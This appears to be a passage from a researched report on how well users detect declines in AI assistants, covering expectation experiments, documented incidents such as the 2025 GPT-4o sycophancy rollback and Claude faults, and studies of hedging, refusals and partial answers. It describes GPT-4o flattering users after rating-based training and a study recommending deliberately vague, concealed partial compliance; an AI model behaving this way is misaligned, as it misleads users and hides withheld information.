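Experiments can separate the effects of a model and its reputation by describing the same model to people in different ways. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models. Beforehand, participants saw a web page that described their model correctly, as a stronger model, or as a weaker one. Someone might use GPT-3.5 while believing it was GPT-5, or the reverse. Participants worked with the model to recreate a picture, write to an employer and invent funny phrases from sets of letters.

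Before the tasks, participants who had read an inflated description rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who had read an understated one. According to Morabito and colleagues, the two groups' ratings were closer after they worked with the model but still differed. The description had no measurable effect on the quality of the finished work, but stronger models did produce better work.

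Participants who read inflated descriptions of their model were less impressed after the tasks than before. This was partly because they had weaker models on average, since the best model in a family could not be oversold. But even with the model's true strength held constant, ratings fell more when the description was more exaggerated. An exaggerated launch could similarly leave users disappointed with a model that has not changed since its release.

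Participants given inflated descriptions of the model also worked differently, most clearly on the funny phrases. They sent more and shorter messages, such as demands to try again, and submitted phrases closer to the model's own wording. Participants who expected a weak model sent longer messages and built on its suggestions more often. If the same happens in ordinary use, users' expectations could change the answers they get, although the quality of the results did not measurably differ in this experiment.

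Users' ratings of the model changed mainly with whether they felt it had met their expectations and how confident they had become in working with it. The quality of the work they produced did not predict the change, but quality was measured so roughly that a real link could easily have gone undetected. GPT-5 graded the work, and its grades correlated with human raters' grades at only about 0.3. The human raters agreed with one another no better, which suggests that the tasks were hard to grade.

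A label can also make a model seem worse. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, offered people a choice between two versions of a made-up model. One had five stars for performance and a poor energy rating, and the other had three stars and a good energy rating. Both were really GPT-4o mini. The 68 people who chose the three-star version were less satisfied than the 105 who chose the five-star one (median 5.33 against 6.00) and also rated its quality lower. Participants picked their own version, though, so the two groups may have differed from the start. For example, people who choose the greener option might judge AI more harshly in general.

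Other experiments have tested AI help that does not exist. When people feel or perform better with a sham feature, researchers call this a placebo effect. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, told people that an AI would watch them through their webcam and adjust the difficulty of word puzzles to suit them. Nothing actually adjusted the puzzles. In the experiment where everyone tried the puzzles both with and without the supposed help, the 75 participants analysed expected to solve about three more of the 40 puzzles with it. Afterwards, they still rated their performance higher with the help, although they had solved about 61% of the puzzles either way.

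The effect depended on the set-up. In another experiment by Kosch and colleagues, each person got only one version of the puzzles. The webcam story did not significantly raise ratings, but a simpler story did so by telling people that the difficulty adjusted to their mistakes.

People can also expect AI to help when they have been told that it won't. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, told some participants that an AI system had made earlier users slower to succeed and more stressed, and told others that it had helped. Both groups expected to do better with it. There was no AI, but when the screen showed it as active, participants identified letters about 7 milliseconds faster and were right 90.1% of the time instead of 89.4%. Effects this small would hardly matter to a chatbot user, but the optimism might, because people who expect more are more easily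 disappointed.

Raised expectations do not always affect how people later rate a tool. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students clicked on targets with an ordinary computer mouse and were sometimes told beforehand that AI was assisting it. The claim raised expected performance from 3.6 to about 5.6 out of 7 but made no significant difference to speed, errors, or later ratings of workload and usability. In interviews, however, most participants said they had noticed the AI's support, and some described the mouse as smoother or faster.

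The mouse experiment had only 28 participants, so it could have missed a small effect. People clicking on a target also see at once whether they have hit it, which may quickly correct a false belief about the mouse. Someone reading a fluent answer often gets no such feedback, so a label may influence their opinion for longer. Each of these experiments took place in a single session, and none measured whether people thought an assistant had got worse, so they do not show how long these effects last or how often they lead to complaints about decline.

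### Complaints when standards are rising

The Arena results show that people can judge models more harshly even when the models stay the same, but not that any particular complaint is mistaken. Chen, Zheng and Zhu excluded 23 model names whose underlying model could change, including chatgpt-4o-latest. The excluded models are the ones most like the assistants people complain about, and providers have confirmed some of those complaints.

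Answer quality can also decline while users' standards rise. A user may be stricter than a year ago and still be right that last week's update broke something. Blaming all complaints on rising standards would hide that fault, but taking every complaint at face value would mean counting some faults that never existed.

The timing of complaints gives some indication of their cause. A rise of 1.71 points a month is about 0.4 points a week, too slow to explain a sudden wave of complaints. Such a wave more likely comes from a change in the service or from publicity, as when patients in New Zealand reported side effects after news stories. A slow increase in dissatisfaction over a year is much harder to interpret, because either rising standards or a slow decline in quality could produce it.

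A provider could separate rising standards from changes in the model by having people judge a frozen model alongside the current one. Suppose that over six months the share of answers people reject rises by 10 percentage points for the current model and by 6 for the frozen one. Rising standards can account for about 6 of the 10 points, and the other 4 need a different explanation. This works only if people ask both models similar questions. Chen, Zheng and Zhu also caution against reporting only the adjusted figure, which is 4 points in this example. If people now need more from an assistant, their lower satisfaction is real even when the model is as good as before.

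Users can compare a saved answer with a new one instead of judging whether the new one is good enough. They can send the old prompt again and have someone show them both answers in random order, without dates. This comparison does not depend on remembering how good the assistant used to seem. On Arena, choices between two answers stayed stable in 2024 while outright rejections rose. One prompt is not enough, because answers vary by chance.

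## Documented declines and unannounced model switches

A user who compares saved answers can tell that an assistant has changed, but not what the provider did to it. In a few cases the provider later published the cause and the dates, which makes it possible to check when users noticed, what they thought had happened and whether they were right.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the rollout in ChatGPT on Friday. It had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), two days of usage data and user feedback showed that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI edited the system prompt late Sunday night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24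 hours.

Users described the problem correctly but could not have seen its cause. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported their complaints, and OpenAI agreed that the update had made the model too flattering. The update had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, along with several other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

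OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update had generally looked good, though none of those it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who got the new version seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, preferences and usage. The only warning came from some expert testers at the company, who felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

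Users' ratings helped to get the ChatGPT update released, but OpenAI withdrew it within days amid users' complaints. Users may have liked flattery in a single reply, which is all a thumbs-up rates, and found it irritating or worrying only when it followed every message. Alternatively, most users may have liked the new version throughout while a minority objected, and even a small minority of ChatGPT's users is a great many people. OpenAI's account does not establish which explanation is right. Either way, the written complaints were more useful than the ratings because users described what was wrong in them.

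### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

In August and September 2025, Claude had three unrelated faults at overlapping times. McAllister (2025), in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, gave Anthropic's account of them:

| Fault | Dates | Requests affected | What users could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service sent ordinary requests to servers meant for very long prompts | August 5 to September 4 | 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour, on August 31 | Worse answers, often several in a row |
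| Misconfigured servers favoured very unlikely word pieces | August 25 to September 2 | Some requests to Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code |
| A compiler bug sometimes discarded the likeliest word piece | August 25 to September 12 | Some requests to Haiku 3.5, probably also to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Lower-quality answers that came and went |

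Complaints surged on August 29, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the first fault much more common. For more than three weeks before that, the fault had affected less than 1% of Sonnet 4 requests, and Anthropic had not recognised any pattern in users' reports. If a fault hits a user's requests at random, raising its rate from 0.8% to 16% cuts the number of answers the user needs to notice it by a factor of about 400. The surge cannot be attributed to this fault alone, because the other two had begun a few days earlier and one of them produced stray Thai characters, which are easy to spot.

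The first fault was also concentrated on certain users. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, but McAllister did not give the number of messages per person, so that figure may combine many people who got one bad reply with some who got many. People who used Claude through other companies' clouds rarely encountered the fault. At its peak it affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service, and on Google's it affected less than 0.0004%.

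Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final result can still pass. The compiler bug was especially hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could produce different results for which token was most likely. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a related problem. They removed it on August 26, believing they had fixed the cause, which exposed a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method of picking the top candidates.

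Users' reports were hard to interpret too. The faults produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic also had no clear way to link online complaints to recent changes in its systems, and the change of August 29 had seemed routine. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes an objection from Mike Hearn, a Hacker News commenter, who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic checks on single pieces of code) and by Anthropic's plan to rely even more on evaluations. Unit tests might have caught the compiler bug, but probably not the misrouting, which depended on live traffic.

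Anthropic confirmed two faults on September 9, eleven days after the surge in complaints and five weeks after the first fault began. The notice, part of *Model output quality* (2025), covered Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5. Anthropic was still monitoring reports about Opus 4.1. On September 17, it disclosed that Opus 4.1 had also produced corrupted output from August 25 to 28, so at least some of the people who complained about that model may have been right before Anthropic confirmed the problem.

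If Anthropic's account is correct, many users had the wrong explanation. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that the September 9 notice responded to accusations that the company had degraded Claude to save money. Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load, a claim outsiders can't check. But users who suspected the way Anthropic was running the model, rather than the model itself, were right about the general source of the problem.

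### Two Claude Code faults in 2026

The next large wave of complaints about Claude concerned Claude Code. Anthropic started investigating them in early March 2026, after lowering the default reasoning effort. Two more faults followed while those complaints were still coming in, which made the new problems harder to tell from the old one.

The first of the two began on March 26. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it made earlier edits. It also stores text it has already processed, which makes the next message cheaper and faster, but the stored text expires if the user is away long enough. To make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break, Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, but a bug repeated the deletion at every later turn. If the user sent a message while the model was in the middle of an action, even its current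 reasoning was deleted.

Users accurately described the effects, reporting that the assistant was forgetful and repetitive and made odd choices of tools. Some also reported hitting their usage limits sooner, which Anthropic believes came from the same bug, because each deletion forced the service to process text again. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. It has not published the share of sessions affected, but users who never left a session idle for an hour would not have encountered the bug.

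The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, which few tests imitate. An internal experiment and an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning also hid it, so engineers missed it even when they tried the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

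The second fault was the instruction to be brief, which Anthropic added on April 16 along with Opus 4.7 and removed on April 20. It limited final replies to 100 words and text between actions to 25 words, and it applied to Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Weeks of testing had found no harm. Anthropic later removed the lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed the 3% drop.

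No single user could have established a decline of that size by counting bad answers. If the share of good answers fell from 80% to 77%, the standard test from the 20-answers-a-week example would need about 2,900 answers from before the change and another 2,900 from after it, but the instruction lasted only four days. Users could see at once that the model wrote less, but not whether the change had made the code worse.

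In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) reports a claim of a much bigger decline. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in Claude's code quality. That figure is hard to compare with Anthropic's 3%, which isolates the effect of one instruction, because Kennedy's would reflect every change at once, including any in his team's own tasks. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1, which is little evidence of a decline.

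Anthropic published its explanation on April 23, four weeks after the first of these two faults began. Before that, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, many people speculated that the company had deliberately weakened Claude to control costs or free computing power for Mythos, a stronger model it was testing. Anthropic denied this. Axios also mentioned the theory that users had got used to Claude and were noticing its flaws more. That may have been true of some users, but it would not have explained the faults Anthropic later confirmed.

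The theory about costs was closer to the truth. According to Anthropic, nobody meant to lower quality and the model's weights had not changed, but both faults came from attempts at savings, one meant to make resumed sessions cheaper and faster and the other to shorten a wordy model's output. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes a commenter who thought speed was an excuse for cutting Anthropic's own costs. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied to such doubts with an extreme case, in which resuming a session of 900,000 tokens would use up a significant part of the customer's allowance. The saving could have benefited both Anthropic and its customers, so it does not show whether cutting Anthropic's costs or helping customers was the stronger motive.

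### Switches to another model

Users can be right that a different model is answering them without knowing whether its answers are worse. In September 2025, paying ChatGPT users complained that they were being switched from their chosen model when a conversation became emotional or touched on legal matters. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who objected to "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers". Users could not turn the switching off, and it was not clear when it happened.

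They had identified the cause correctly. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on September 28, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI had started testing a safety routing system. It worked message by message and could temporarily pass sensitive conversations to GPT-5 or a reasoning model. OpenAI had mentioned the plan before, but the individual switches were easy to miss. Turley said that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, which helps only users who already suspect a switch. OpenAI did not say what share of messages it rerouted.

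Turley said the other models were meant to handle these conversations with extra care. A more cautious reply may be better for a person in distress, even if it feels like an intrusion, but may be a fault when a novelist is writing a sad scene. The complaints are therefore good evidence that people noticed the routing, but they do not show that answer quality fell.

A case from February 2026 is better documented. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a post on Hacker News, a subscriber reported that OpenAI's programming assistant Codex had worked normally in the morning but suddenly became much slower and felt different in the afternoon. The subscriber turned on detailed logs and found an entry, dated February 12, showing that the replies were coming from GPT-5.2, an older model.

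In a statement that a user quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI said automatic checks for suspicious cybersecurity activity had rerouted some users to an older model. It planned to add notices to Codex, and users could verify their identity to get the newer model back. OpenAI did not say what share of users was affected. Some affected users were doing ordinary work and thought the checks had flagged them by mistake.

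Slowness alone would have been a poor clue, because speed depends on how busy the service is as well as on the model. In the same forum thread, another user found GPT-5.3-Codex about three times slower than the 5.2 version and wondered whether heavy demand at launch was to blame. On February 12, the slowdown came with a switch in the other direction, from 5.3 to 5.2, so the subscriber was right to look for a record.

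When the switch happened again, the subscriber wrote that it was now easy to notice. That could well be true, because someone who has worked with one model all morning has a fresh basis for comparison. But nobody counted the times Codex felt different while the log showed the usual model. To measure how well they can tell, users would have to write down a guess each time before checking the log, including on days when nothing seems wrong.

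By April, rerouted users got a notice in the product, and the response logs showed the model's name (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*). Repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute everything from an account. Developers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models get a more obvious sign. OpenAI tells them that if it withdraws access for this reason, their requests will return an error instead of an answer.

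GitHub, whose Copilot assistant offers models from several companies, announced a comparable switch while it was happening. On July 20, 2026, it posted that requests to GPT-5.3-Codex were failing and that it was sending traffic elsewhere (GitHub, 2026). The notice came 36 minutes after GitHub first said it was investigating, and it meant that users did not have to infer the cause from the answers.

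Some switches leave a record that few people read. InfoQ relays reports from Reddit that Claude Code hands parts of a job to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, more often than users expect, and that only its most detailed logs show this. One user said a drop in quality is obvious in a conversation, where a person can step in, but an automated process may carry the resulting error through three more tasks before anyone sees it.

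### Turning impressions into evidence

During the Claude Code complaints, users exchanged prompts, benchmark results and pairs of answers to the same request. A prompt that others can rerun is better evidence than an impression, but showing a decline also requires results from before it.

Old logs can supply that earlier evidence. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning and 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file). According to InfoQ, Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from studying the code first to editing it straight away, and that its reasoning had become measurably shallower.

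The logs are much better evidence than memory, because Claude Code wrote them before anyone knew what the analysis would look for. Still, the sessions came from a limited set of users whose projects may have changed over the same weeks, and less research before an edit does not always mean a worse edit. The logs also can't identify the cause, because lower reasoning effort and lost reasoning history could both have made the model look hasty. InfoQ concluded that the symptoms closely matched Anthropic's explanation, although Anthropic had not verified every claim in the analysis. According to LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), Laurenzo concluded more broadly that the company had fundamentally changed how Claude Code works. Anthropic, however, traced the complaints to separate changes, each of which it could reverse.

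After Anthropic announced that it had removed the instruction to be brief, one user reported on Reddit that similar wording was still in the system prompt, and wrote a script that countered it before each edit. The user found that the results improved, and InfoQ took this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. The evidence is weak because the user knew when the script was running, and the script also included other instructions, such as to reread the source material.

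Users can most easily pool reports of problems that take no judgement to recognize. On March 10, 2026, people in the forum thread *Temporary issue or best available model has been actually downgraded* (2026) found that they could no longer use GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex, though both models had worked the day before. They listed the affected plans, both free and paid, and saw that everyone got the same error message. A few such reports are enough to rule out a mistake by one user.

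Shared tests can also mislead many people at once, as the list of prime numbers did in 2023. Asking the assistant is unreliable too. According to Axios, the analyst Patrick Moorhead asked Claude about the complaints, and it replied that Anthropic had made real changes but that the most extreme theories of secret weakening overstated them. The answer turned out to be reasonable, but a model generally can't inspect how its provider is running it, so the reply may only have reflected what people had already written online.

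The best evidence that users' reports contained real information is Anthropic's own account of how it used them. It said that detailed community reports helped it isolate the faults of 2025. In 2026, it said that the people who sent feedback from within Claude Code, or posted specific, reproducible examples, had enabled it to find and fix the problems.

### How often people report a decline

Collections of complaints cover far more people than these incidents do, but they do not record what had changed. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gathered 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots, dated November 2022 to June 2025. It used GPT-4.1 mini to extract the risks and problems users mentioned, then grouped similar ones into themes.

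| Theme | Share of all reported problems |
|---|---|
| Performance degradation over time | 2.19% |
| Performance degradation | 1.83% |
| Degradation from quantization (storing a model's numbers less precisely) | 0.44% |
| Unclear model versions | 0.54% |
| Hallucinations, for comparison | 3.95% |

The first theme most clearly matches a perceived decline. Adding the next two gives 4.46%, slightly more than for hallucinations (facts or sources the model invented). That total may be too high, because "performance degradation" could include complaints that a model was weak or slow, not that it had got worse. The percentages are shares of reported problems, not of users or conversations. Li and colleagues collected top-ranking posts, which probably favours complaints that other people agreed with, and they did not check whether any model had declined.

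*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) tracks opinion in 668,063 Reddit posts from October 2022 to December 2025. The researchers used an AI model to classify the tone of posts that mentioned a single AI system, then compared the periods before and after each release. Opinion improved after most Claude releases. The exception was Claude 4.1, after which the share of negative posts rose by 6.4 percentage points. Claude 4.1 came out on August 5, 2025, the day the first of Anthropic's three faults began, so the posts that followed probably include complaints about those faults.

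The timing is suggestive, but negative posts are a poor measure of declining answers. The study's largest rise in negative posts, 16 points, followed the release of DeepSeek's R1 model. Rahimzadeh and colleagues attributed this mainly to new users who kept encountering errors and downtime, and many of those who discussed R1's abilities admired them. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, negative posts rose by 10.3 points. More people wrote that performance had declined, but many were also angry about losing a familiar model. The study also compares long periods, averaging 104 days for Google's models, which can obscure users' reactions in the first days, when complaints are most useful for identifying a particular change.

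### The selection problem

The incidents described here are on record because users complained and the provider then investigated and published a cause. In signal detection terms, the confirmed declines are hits. The record leaves out false alarms (complaints when there was no decline) and misses (declines that drew no complaints), so it can't show whether users are usually right when many of them say an assistant has got worse.

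Two invented cases show how much this can hide. Both providers confirm three declines:

| | Perceptive users | Unperceptive users |
|---|---|---|
| Real declines | 4 | 40 |
| Declines that set off a wave of complaints | 4 | 4 |
| Waves of complaints without a decline | 1 | 36 |
| Declines the provider confirms | 3 | 3 |
| Share of declines that users caught | 100% | 10% |
| Share of waves that were justified | 80% | 10% |

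Someone who reads only the published explanations would see the same three successes in both cases. The actual figures for any assistant are unknown.

The confirmed incidents are probably not typical declines. Most involved programmers, who have logs and can see when code breaks. The GPT-4o update changed the model's manner, which anyone can notice. A small loss of factual accuracy might go undocumented. Even the first Anthropic fault of 2025 might have lasted much longer if it had continued to affect only 0.8% of requests.

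A confirmed fault also does not make every complaint from that period correct. After Anthropic fixed Claude Code and explained what had gone wrong, one user told the company that the tool had been barely usable for the past couple of days. The complaint alone does not show whether the user had met a new fault, had a run of bad luck, or was reading every answer with more suspicion than before.

More recent complaints are just as hard to judge. In July 2026, Vaughan (2026) wrote about developers who complained that their legitimate work had set off OpenAI's cybersecurity check, which could move them from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-5.2. The check exists, but the individual complaints are unconfirmed. The model name in a session's log could show whether a switch took place, but not whether the check had made a mistake.

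A provider could use its own records to estimate how often users raise false alarms about answer quality and how often they miss real declines. It would have to list and date every surge in complaints and every change to the service before trying to match them. It would also have to measure answer quality, even on days when nobody complained. Surges with no measurable decline would suggest false alarms, and measured declines with no surge would suggest misses. Outsiders can do part of this by running the same tests every day, but they can't see all the complaints users send to the provider or all the changes it makes.

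## Hedged, refused and partial answers

Some users complain that an assistant has become evasive rather than wrong, saying that it hedges, adds warnings, declines to answer or talks around the question. Whether this is a decline in quality depends on what the assistant would otherwise have written, because "I don't know" is worse than a correct answer but better than a false one that someone acts on.

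### Four limited answers to one question

Suppose that someone who takes lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, asks whether they can use ibuprofen for a sore back. A good answer would be that many people can for a few days, but that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, together with lisinopril, can harm the kidneys. It would add that the risk is greater for older people, people with kidney disease and people who also take a diuretic, and that paracetamol is the usual alternative. An assistant could fall short of this answer, or seem to, in four ways:

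| | What the assistant writes | What the user can see | Has quality fallen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest doubt | "I'm not sure, but I think the two together can strain the kidneys." | The answer may be wrong | Only if the model had good grounds to be firm |
| Routine disclaimer | The good answer, plus "I'm an AI, not a doctor." | A warning, but not whether this answer is doubtful | Hardly |
| Open refusal | "I can't advise on combining medicines." | There is no answer | Yes, unless the answer would have been wrong or harmful |
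| Silent partial answer | "Many people take painkillers with blood pressure tablets. Take them with food and follow the packet." | What looks like a complete answer | Yes, because the kidney risk is missing |

Doubt is informative only if the model expresses it more often when it is likely to be wrong. A disclaimer on every medical answer does not help users pick out the bad ones. A partial answer with no sign that anything is missing is the hardest to recognise, because users miss omissions even in ordinary answers. It counts as withheld effort if the system could have included the warning.

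*Curbside Chatbots* (2026) collected 35,055 answers to mental health questions from 41 models. While 85% of the answers recommended seeing a professional, only 11% included a disclaimer that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. One model, Qwen 3.5 Plus, included the disclaimer in 91% of its answers. If a provider switches models, a user could therefore see disclaimers appear on nearly every answer, or disappear, even though the advice is as good as before.

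### Doubt and the chance to check

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested how an AI's expressions of doubt affect people's decisions. Each of 404 people answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. For some participants, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for others with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

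| | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Wish to use the system (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% (by coincidence) | 74.2% | |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people made better decisions and were less willing to use the system. Doubt expressed impersonally had no significant effect compared with the AI that expressed no doubt.

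Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges could still help because half of the AI's answers were wrong. In an exploratory analysis, a first-person hedge raised the share of correct decisions from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong, and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. If $p$ is the share of the AI's answers that are right, a random hedge changes the share of correct decisions by

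$$8.4\,(1-p) - 3.0\,p$$

percentage points on average. This is positive only if $p$ is below about 74%. With the figures for impersonal doubt, the limit is about 57%. Both limits are rough, but they suggest that random hedging would do more harm than good in an assistant that is right 90% of the time. Such an assistant would have to hedge mainly on the answers that are wrong.

Participants who saw some hedges may also have become more careful with the other answers. They were right on 73.6% of the questions where the AI's answer had no hedge, compared with 63.9% for participants who saw no hedges at all. These figures come from separate statistical models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

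In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% with "I'm sure it's". An update that changes the phrases a model uses most could therefore change how much people rely on it, even if the facts in its answers stay the same.

People benefit less from a model's expressed doubt when they cannot check its answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that an answer from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o was right, using only the model's explanation. Participants who read ordinary explanations gave a right answer a higher estimate than a wrong one about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the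 right answer 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that the explanations did not convey.

Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length and confidence of the explanations. Participants gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer or worded more confidently. But longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", a difference that could be due to chance. An update that makes answers longer may therefore look like an improvement when accuracy has not changed.

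When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates were closer to the truth, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They could recognise a doubtful answer but had no better one to give. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants who overruled the model were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues could search the web, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

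Some ways of showing doubt can discourage checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Some participants saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, others a score for each step of the argument, and others shading on the doubtful words. None of these improved accuracy, which was 62% to 65%, compared with 66% for people who saw no uncertainty. Shading raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Scores for each step reduced the share of questions on which people opened a link from 56% to 32%.

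Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores for each step made people feel able to judge the answer without outside sources. That is a problem if the scores are wrong, and the researchers note that models' uncertainty estimates are often overconfident. The study does not directly contradict Kim and colleagues' result, because a number or a coloured word may affect readers differently from a plain "I'm not sure".

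### Refusals and smooth partial answers

People who get an open refusal at least know to look elsewhere, but they dislike it. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated 18 AI answers to questions about subjects such as health, law and finance. None, two or four of the answers were refusals, depending on the group. Half of the rest were true and half were false.

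Participants rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones, so they could partly tell them apart. They were still much more satisfied with a false answer than with a refusal. Satisfaction averaged about 3.8 out of 5 for a true answer, 3.0 for a false one and 1.2 for a refusal without a reason. Giving a brief reason, such as that the AI had found conflicting information, raised satisfaction with refusals to 1.9 when they were rare, but made no clear difference when they were frequent.

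Participants did not think a system that sometimes refused was more accurate when it did answer, and Nahar and colleagues conclude that they did not see refusals as a sign of caution. But participants had no reason to see them that way, because refusals replaced true and false answers equally, and half of the remaining answers were false in every group. The experiment cannot show whether people would recognise a system that refuses mainly when it would otherwise be wrong. False answers also had no consequences for participants, unlike a false answer about someone's own medicine.

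A vague answer can avoid much of the dissatisfaction that a refusal causes. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected 3,840 ratings from 480 people who role-played having a harmless or harmful reason for a request, such as asking how to make fire without matches to go camping or to destroy evidence. The chatbot could comply fully, refuse flatly, refuse with a reason, or decline but offer related information. It could also give what the researchers call partial compliance, a deliberately vague or incomplete answer that sounds cooperative and doesn't mention refusing.

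Participants rated all four limited answers below full compliance. Partial compliance came closest, lowering ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction, transparency and willingness to use the chatbot again less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Participants thus found partial compliance more open about what it disclosed than a flat refusal, even though it was designed to hide that it was holding something back. They did not see a full answer to the same request, so they could not check what was missing.

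Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance as a way to limit harm without driving users away. This makes sense for a request that might be dangerous, because withholding the details is what limits the harm. For the question about ibuprofen, however, a refusal could send the user to a pharmacist, while a partial answer that reads as complete could lead them to take the tablets. The study measured how people felt about the answers, not what they understood or would have done next. Its closest test of a partial answer that admits the gap was a reply that declined but offered related information. People liked this reply less than the partial answer that didn't mention the gap, though the two also differed in content.

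The nine models that Zheng and colleagues tested used partial compliance less often than other kinds of refusal. The programs that score answers during training also tended to give partial compliance low scores. Training that relied more on users' ratings could lead models to use it more, much as thumbs-up ratings helped make GPT-4o more flattering.

In ordinary conversations, users also react much more to refusals than to hedges. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. An AI model labelled each reply as accepting the answer, checking it (such as by asking for a source) or challenging it. The table shows the ratio of checks or challenges to acceptances when the answer contained a hedge or refusal, as a multiple of the ratio when it did not, after adjusting for factors such as topic,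 length and model.

| The answer contained | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| A hedge | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| A refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| A refusal, when the conversation began as a search for information | 1.83 | 2.93 |

These are associations, and people who get refusals may be asking different things from people who don't. A user who checked a hedged answer on the web and then carried on would count as accepting it. Biswas and Lin identified hedges by their wording, and hedging phrases appeared in 62% of the answers from Grok, xAI's assistant. Many of these were probably habits of style, and users may have learned to ignore them. A partial answer that isn't marked as partial contains no such phrase, so this method could not find it.

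Users should therefore notice an increase in refusals fairly quickly. Suppose a user gets 20 answers a week and the share of refusals rises from 1% to 5%. If they say "worse" whenever they see two or more refusals in a week, they catch the change in 26% of weeks and raise a false alarm in under 2% of weeks when the rate hasn't changed. If the provider then replaces the refusals with vague answers, complaints will probably fall, because users may not realize they still lack the information.

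### How often current models guess

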